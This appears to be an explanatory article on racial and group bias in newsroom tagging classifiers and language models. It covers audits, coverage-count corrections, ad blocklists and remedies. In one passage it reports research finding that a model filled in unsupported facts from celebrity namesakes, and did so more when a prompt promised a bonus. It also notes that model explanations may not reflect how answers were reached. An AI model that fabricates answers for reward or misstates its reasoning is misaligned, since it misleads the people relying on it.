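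Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. The models' explanations suggest a reason. In its explanations, Hy4 Preview treated contempt for "these women" as personal dislike, but treated the same words about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed the version about women. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the errors.

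None of the four models clearly missed more hateful statements about Black people than about other groups. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged harmless statements about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 7.8. That is a difference of three or four sentences across 96 harmless templates. Among 28 combinations of model and group, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

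The same formula can compare topic labels if an error is counted whenever the classifier doesn't give a story the label for its group. The audited classifier would fail on every story about Asian Americans, because it has no Asian-related labels. A test of the "blacks" label alone would show only that these stories scored low, which is the correct result for that label.

### Headlines about race and other headlines

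*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* also varies both group and context. The researchers told four language models to adopt personas, such as a 25-year-old Black male, and rate their emotional reactions to 600 headlines. The models gave more negative ratings as Black personas than as white ones, even for headlines unrelated to race. To compare this gap between race-related and other headlines, two of the researchers independently picked out headlines about race, immigration or policing and, after discussion, agreed on 42.

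The researchers compared the groups with an odds ratio, the odds of a more positive rating for a Black persona divided by the odds for a white one. A ratio below 1 means the Black persona got more negative ratings. The median ratio was 0.61 on the race-related headlines and 0.59 on the 558 others, so the disparity was about the same for both.

The similar medians partly hide differences between the models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the median ratio was 0.60 on other headlines and 0.48 on race-related ones, where the disparity was therefore larger. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the disparity was smaller on race-related headlines, with a ratio of 0.80 compared with 0.49 on others. Only 7 of 92 tests found a significant interaction between race and subject, but there were so few race-related headlines that the tests could miss a moderate one.

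The study substituted only the persona, since its race-related headlines were not edited versions of the others. An auditor of the "blacks" label can improve on this by editing both the group and the context. The study is still a reason to report the group effect separately for each context, because an average may combine a strong effect in stories about heating with a weak one in stories about racism.

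### Replacing the classifier with a language model

A newsroom could replace the old classifier with a current language model that chooses tags from a list. The model would probably recognise "BLM", and the list could include Asian Americans. Editors could also give the model a written rule for each label, which the audited classifier can't use.

A written rule may not work as intended. Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, yet Hy4 Preview's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and the model applied it literally. A tagging rule that gave voting and housing as examples of stories about Black Americans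 might similarly lead a model to reject a story about a Black theatre company.

Language models can also use information about the people in a story that the story doesn't mention. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. When a text contradicted the facts about the famous person, all three models followed the text. But when the text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the text used an invented name. It also did this for age and country, but less often. Of these unsupported answers, 98.6 percent were true of the famous person, so a check against the facts would have passed nearly all of them.

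If a tagger did the same with race, it might apply a label for Black Americans to a report about a Black senator's farm bill, even though the report never mentions race. That label would be wrong under Pew's rule, though not under every standard. Human coders might miss the problem because they may also recognise the senator.

Wang and Song eliminated the effect in their experiment either by telling the model that the person might merely share a celebrity's name or by replacing names with a placeholder. The reminder wouldn't suit news, where a story that names a senator is about that senator. Masking names could work, but it would remove information that some standards allow a tagger to use. A prompt that promised a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate of unsupported answers by 12.4 points, so a tagging prompt should make it easy for the model to assign no racial label.

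None of these studies tested topic labels. Their evidence comes from hate speech, imaginary emotions and judgements about individuals, so it applies to news tagging only by analogy. The evidence is also mixed on whether choosing a different model would help. Törnberg found similar biases in models from nine organisations and warns that switching models may not remove them. But in Wang and Song's test, changing the group altered the verdict on 10.5 percent of hateful templates for Hy4 Preview and only 0.9 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

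The newsroom can test this by giving the old classifier and the proposed replacement the same edited stories. If the replacement returns only tags, the auditor can use the share of stories that get the label instead of the average score. The order of the choices in a prompt can also change a language model's answer. In the headline study, the researchers ran each prompt six times with the choices in different orders and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed. An auditor could shuffle the tag list in the same way. The auditor could also save the edited stories and repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

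## What a wrong group label does in newsroom tools

Readers rarely see an article's tags, but tags affect which articles they come across and which ones earn money. Parrucci writes that the Times uses tags to build collections of articles, send alerts, improve search results and recommend stories. It also uses them to track its own coverage, search its archive, place advertising and syndicate articles. The same wrong label can be a small nuisance in one of these uses and cost an outlet money in another.

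### Representational and allocative harm

In a 2017 keynote, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm from biased software. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Researcher Details Real-World Dangers*. A representational harm comes from how a system depicts or names a group, or from leaving the group out. In a newsroom, the resources a label can withhold are readers, advertising money and editors' attention.

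Researchers who study language software long paid far more attention to representational harm than to allocative harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, lists four papers with techniques for allocative harms and more than 40 for stereotyping, which is one form of representational harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a wider review of AI ethics measures, lists 198 that signal allocative harm and 104 that signal representational harm. It sorts each measure by how its source paper framed it, so a difference in error rates between groups could count as either kind.

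Representational harms can also lead to allocative ones. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that they often come first, but that they also do damage of their own, for instance when a stereotype is used to justify oppression.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that researchers use "harm" both for what a system does and for what results. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things a system does, and reserve "harm" for the result, which is that these acts further entrench a social hierarchy. They define stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treating some trait as a mark of belonging. Demeaning also sets a group apart, to its disadvantage, but without making the trait a mark of belonging. Erasure presents a set of groups as simpler or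 more alike than they are.

Their framework is for software that writes text, but it can be extended to tags. A "blacks" label on a story about anti-Asian hate is a form of erasure, since it treats two groups as interchangeable. A list of 600 labels with none for Asian Americans is also erasure, but research on image tagging has a better term for a missing label. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) calls it "alienating" when a system ignores that group membership matters to what a picture shows. The Black Lives Matter fundraising story that scored 0.02 is a similar case.

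Corvi and colleagues hold that the entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces its output, though effects on people's beliefs may come later. On that view, a wrong label does harm as soon as a tool produces it. Someone who thinks harm requires an injured person would want to know who saw the label and what they did next, but the audit has no data on either.

### Topic pages, alerts and recommendations

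A topic page lists the articles that carry a certain tag. If a news site built one from the "blacks" label, the page would include the Fox News story about anti-Asian hate. A reader who came for news about Black Americans would waste a few seconds on it. The harm to Asian American readers would be greater, because the classifier has no label that could put the story on a page about their group.

The fundraising story would be missing from the topic page, and readers would have no way to tell. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that the classifier would also miss coverage of newer subjects such as the #SayHerName movement and the US government's campaigns against diversity programmes. A missing tag affects search less because search can also match an article's words, so a search for "BLM" would still find the fundraising story. Tags matter more in an archive, where a researcher decades later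 may not know which words reporters used. Syndication can spread an error further if other outlets receive the tag with the story and keep it after the first outlet corrects it.

A false positive in a news alert interrupts readers with a subject they didn't ask about, and a false negative means they miss something they wanted to know at once. The label's name also matters because it may appear on a phone screen without context. In February 2026, Google sent a news alert about the BAFTA film awards, where a man with Tourette's syndrome had involuntarily shouted a racial slur. The alert invited readers to "See more on" the slur, which it spelled out in full, according to TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for 'Sinners' News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026).

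Google removed the alert from users' devices and said that AI was not involved. According to NDTV's *Google "Deeply Sorry" After Notification For BAFTA Uses N-Word*, the company said that its tools had detected the word in several online reports and that its safety systems for notifications had failed. This case involved a text label of a sort, but the label wasn't a false positive, because the coverage was about the slur. An alert headed "blacks" would be far milder, but it too could offend readers while leading them to the right story. Renaming the label would solve that problem but wouldn't correct any of the classifier's scores.

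In a recommender, one wrong label can affect many later recommendations. Someone who opens the story about anti-Asian hate might be offered stories about Black Americans and click on none of them. Depending on its design, the recommender might then show that reader fewer such stories. A story that wrongly lacks the label doesn't reach the readers who follow the subject, so it gets fewer clicks, and an editor may conclude that the subject is unpopular. Bhargava and colleagues also report a subjective impression that articles with high "blacks" scores leaned left. If they did, recommendations based on the label would partly sort readers by politics.

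Facebook made a much cruder recommendation error when its software offered more "videos about primates" to people watching a Daily Mail video that featured Black men. The newspaper uploaded the video in June 2020, and Facebook apologised and disabled the feature in September 2021, according to Michigan Public (2021). The error concerned a video, so it is only an analogy for a classifier that reads articles. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes this type of error in image tagging, where a tag that is harmless in itself becomes demeaning on a picture of a particular group.

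Another widely reported error is a looser analogy because it involved a photograph, not a label. In June 2020, MSN.com ran a story about racism that the Little Mix singer Jade Thirlwall had faced at school. The Irish Times' *Microsoft's robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers* reports that the software Microsoft used in place of human editors chose a picture of her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock. MSN replaced it. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI editor uses photo of wrong mixed-race popstar* (2020) reports that the remaining staff had instructions to delete the Guardian's article about the mistake if the software published it automatically. Under that arrangement, people could correct the software only after readers might have seen the result.

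### Counting coverage

Editors who use tags to track coverage may not notice wrong labels, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out in the total. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10,000 stories a year, and 500 of them are about Black Americans. The classifier finds 60 percent of these and wrongly labels 2 percent of the others, so it tags 490 stories. That is close to the correct total, although 190 of the tags are wrong and 200 stories are missed. If new vocabulary in a later year cuts the share it finds to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the total falls to 390, and coverage appears to have dropped when it hasn't.

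| Stories | Number | Labelled at 60% recall | Labelled at 40% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Black Americans | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| About something else | 9,500 | 190 | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 490 (4.9%) | 390 (3.9%) |

In the first year, the classifier labels 4.9 percent of stories as being about Black Americans, which is almost exactly the right share. But 190 of those 490 stories, or 39 percent, aren't about Black Americans, and the classifier misses another 200 that are. An editor who read the labelled stories to see how the paper covers Black Americans would get a distorted picture, even though the total is accurate. In the later year, coverage appears to have fallen by a fifth, although the paper published just as many stories about Black Americans as before, and critics might wrongly accuse it of cutting that coverage.

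A change in other coverage can also move the count. Suppose the 2 percent error rate averages 6 percent on police and court stories, which make up a fifth of the other stories, and 1 percent on the rest. If the paper doubles its police and court reporting and cuts other subjects to make room, the average rises to 3 percent and the count to 5.85 percent. Coverage of Black Americans would appear to have risen by 19 percent, although the paper had only printed more police and court stories.

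Someone who knows the error rates can correct the total. The labelled stories are the true ones that the classifier found plus the others that it labelled by mistake:

observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the first year, this gives (0.049 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.05, the true 5 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

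But the error rates have to be current. An analyst who applied the first year's rates to the later count would get (0.039 − 0.02) / 0.58, or 3.3 percent. The false decline would grow from a fifth to a third, which is worse than not correcting at all. With the new recall of 40 percent, the formula again gives 5 percent.

The analyst also has to measure the false positive rate precisely, because it applies to so many stories. If the analyst put it at 1 percent instead of 2, the first year's estimate would be 6.6 percent. Measuring a rate of 2 percent to within half a percentage point takes a random sample of about 3,000 stories that aren't about the group. The formula also corrects only the total and doesn't show which 190 labels are wrong.

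Bhargava and colleagues did not measure recall or the false positive rate, so anyone using the audited classifier to count coverage would first have to label a sample of articles by hand.

### Advertising

Advertisers often use software to keep their ads away from certain stories. The simplest kind checks for words on a blocklist. In June 2020, Marsha Cooke, a senior vice president at Vice Media Group, told NPR in an interview carried by WFAE (2020) that Vice's stories about George Floyd and the protests had "monetized at a rate 57% lower" than its other news. The blocked terms included "George Floyd", "Minneapolis", "Black Lives Matter" and "Black people". One of the advertisers with such a list had just issued a statement supporting Black Lives Matter, according to Next TV's *Vice Renews Call Against Blocking Keywords In News*.

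Tubefilter's *Vice Calls Out Brands For Deeming George Floyd, 'Black Lives Matter' Content* (2020) explains that the 57 percent refers to CPM, the price of a thousand ad views, over the previous month. Revenue also depends on readership, so a protest story with more than 2.3 times the ad views of an ordinary one would still have earned more (1 / 0.43 = 2.3). The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the blocklists, since advertisers may pay less to appear beside any story about violence. A better test would have compared protest stories with and without a blocked phrase. Vice also did the analysis itself and had an interest in the result.

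ViacomCBS, the owner of MTV, told Vice to keep ads for the programme "Revenge Prank" out of articles that contained "protests", "racism", "hate" or "policing", according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Desk's *ViacomCBS told Vice not to run ads in protest articles* (2020). A list like this would also keep the ads out of a story about anti-Asian hate. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reported in April that Google's advertising service blocked the phrase "Black Lives Matter", so advertisers who searched for it couldn't find videos about the movement, including news coverage by NBC and an Australian public broadcaster. YouTube shares advertising revenue with the makers of eligible videos, so the block could have reduced their income.

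Blocklists and blocked searches match words, regardless of what a story is about. Labels meant to describe an article's content are closer to the "blacks" label. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*, a study last updated in February 2021, examined some of these labels, collected from archived copies of web pages. Grapeshot, a tool owned by Oracle, had marked 6,874 of 22,722 Times articles (30.3 percent) as unsafe for advertisers, many of them for crime or for death and injury. Another Oracle tool, Moat, gave the death and injury label to an Economist article on molecular biology, probably because biologists call one process "programmed cell death".

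Two such tools, Moat and Comscore, agreed on only 58.7 percent of 25,730 Wall Street Journal articles. Adalytics reports that 43 percent of the Journal's articles were marked unsafe. If each tool had marked that share, they would have agreed on 51 percent of articles by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.16. Adalytics measured labels, not revenue. Integral Ad Science, another company in the business, disputed Adalytics's claim that some of the data were individual advertisers' blocklists, but that objection doesn't affect the Grapeshot and Moat figures.

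If an advertiser used the "blacks" label to avoid stories, an outlet would lose ad revenue on any story given the label, even one about something else. A story about Black Americans would earn its usual revenue only if the classifier missed it, so a more accurate classifier would exclude more of these stories. If the advertiser instead wanted to appear beside such stories, greater accuracy would help the outlet, because a missing label would cost it a sale.

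Outlets that serve the group have the most to lose. In the City University of New York's study, articles mentioning racism and related issues made up 23 percent of Black media's coverage and 8 percent of mainstream media's. If those articles earned 57 percent less and stories otherwise earned the same, Black outlets would lose 13 percent of their advertising revenue and mainstream outlets 4.6 percent. These losses are illustrations, since Vice's 57 percent figure comes from a single company in an exceptional month. Digiday's *'Time to put their money where their mouth is'* reported in 2020 that keyword blocking hurt minority publishers more. It quotes a British news publisher who said that words such as "black" and "Muslim" often stayed on blocklists because someone had put them there five years earlier.

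### What the audit showed and what it inferred

Bhargava and colleagues showed that the classifier gives wrong scores to some articles, including the Fox News stories about anti-Asian hate and Black Lives Matter fundraising. They inferred that similar errors could cause harm in story discovery, audience targeting and summarisation, but they didn't observe any of these uses. The classifier they examined was part of a research tool, and they describe the classifier as "analogous" in task and design to those used in publishing.

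A reporter who uses the label to look for stories won't find an article that lacks it, unless the tool also searches the text. Harm to readers is harder to infer, because it occurs only if the newsroom uses the label to choose what readers see, nobody corrects it, and readers miss something they would have wanted. Each step is plausible, but one wrong label might hardly affect a recommender that relies mostly on what people click.

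The inference is weakest for summarisation, because a topic classifier doesn't write summaries. A wrong tag could affect a summary only if the newsroom gave the tag to the summarisation program. That program might have learned similar associations from its own training text, but that would need a separate test. Bhargava and colleagues also write that their analysis demonstrates a type of "feedback loop" from old editorial practices to present-day tools. They traced the path from old articles to new scores, but not whether those scores influence later articles or tags, which would be needed to complete a loop.

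Interviews suggest that newsrooms may overlook such effects. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They expected that tailoring news to audiences could narrow what people read. But when the AI tools they used for their own research left out sources or perspectives, the interviewees mostly saw a technical fault that better prompts or models would fix. Published articles don't show what a tool left out, so editors who check only the finished story can't notice it. The study is about generative AI, but a missing tag is just as hard to see.

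### Software meant to reduce bias

Some news executives hope that classifiers will make coverage less biased. They have some reason to, since a classifier applies the same weights to every article, while editors vary, and a reliable count could reveal that a newspaper neglects a group. Bhargava and colleagues cite Law360 and the Los Angeles Times as examples. Both were concerned with slant or a range of viewpoints, not racial labels, and neither provides evidence that the software reduced bias.

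In May 2025, Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, made a set of AI tools mandatory for all stories. The set included a tagging tool and a "bias indicator" that picks out sentences to make more neutral. A few weeks earlier, a LexisNexis executive had accused the newsroom of liberal bias. Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI "bias" detection on all stories* reposts an account by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, who reviewed nearly a dozen of the indicator's suggestions. The indicator often failed to distinguish quotations from a reporter's own words. In a story about a disability and sex discrimination lawsuit, it flagged a line that connected the case to wider problems of ableism and sexism in health care.

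Reporters rejected most of these edits but still had to run the tool. In June more than 90 percent of the newsroom's union signed a petition to make using it voluntary. The account doesn't compare bias in the stories before and after the mandate. The objection to the lawsuit story suggests a risk for coverage of racism. A tool that treats talk of systemic problems as bias would push reporters to describe discrimination as a series of unrelated incidents.

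In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, which adds AI-written viewpoints to opinion articles, though it never launched the "bias meter" that its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted. One of the articles was Gustavo Arellano's column about the removal of Ku Klux Klan members from Anaheim's city council a century earlier. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that the AI's note said some local accounts had presented the 1920s Klan as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". The newspaper removed the note within a day.

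Many news reports left out the end of that sentence, which said that such accounts minimised the Klan's ideological threat. Arellano pointed this out, and the managing editor, Hector Becerra, complained that the press had been imprecise. But he was relieved that there was "no real bias meter", according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. In April 2025 the paper was still using Insights on other opinion pieces but not on news. Insights writes text and doesn't assign labels, so its failure is weak evidence of how a bias classifier would have performed.

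### Responding to a failed label

The quickest response to a failed label is to hide it, which makes most sense for alerts and public topic pages, where readers see the label's name. But the network still computes the score, and a recommender that receives all 600 scores can keep using it. The newsroom therefore also has to remove the score from the inputs to such systems. Hiding the label also removes the correct tags, so people looking for stories about Black Americans have to rely on word searches until there is a replacement.

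In other cases, restricting how people use the label is enough. A researcher can still use it to collect articles, preferably with a low threshold, as long as someone reads them afterwards, but shouldn't use it to compare years or outlets without measuring the error rates for each. A newsroom should stop anyone from using the label to keep ads off stories, even if the label passes every test, because outlets would lose money on correctly labeled stories too.

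Alerts are few enough for an editor to approve each one, as editors at the Times do with every tag. Review works less well for coverage counts if editors only delete wrong labels. In the earlier example, deleting the 190 false positives would change the count from 4.9 percent, which was nearly right, to 3.0 percent. The editors would also have to read a random sample of the unlabelled stories to estimate how many the classifier missed. Dividing the reviewed 3.0 percent by the recall estimated from that sample, 0.6, would give the correct figure of 5 percent.

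A written rule can fill a known gap while the newsroom prepares a better classifier. Parrucci explains that the Times prefers rules partly because its taxonomists can see why a rule matched and can write one for breaking news without training examples. Their rules can also distinguish between things with the same name. For "John Adams", words such as "opera" point to the composer and "federalist" to the president. A rule for "BLM" would need similar clues, because the letters also stand for the Bureau of Land Management.

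Retraining takes the most work, because people have to label new articles under a written standard. It is worth doing for recommendations and long-term coverage tracking, which need too many labels for editors to check. A new classifier will also have different error rates, so a chart that switches from the old one to the new may show a sudden change in coverage that never happened. Running the new classifier on older articles too makes the counts more comparable, though its error rates may still differ from year to year. When the Times adds a term to its vocabulary, it similarly applies the new tag to existing articles.

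A newsroom that buys its tagging software may be unable to retrain it or find out which articles it was trained on. Bhargava and colleagues doubt that vendors will disclose their training data without a broad collective push. They advise newsrooms to test a system before adopting it, using current articles and subjects that are sensitive for their own readers. A newsroom that finds a bad label then can ask the vendor to fix it or choose another product.
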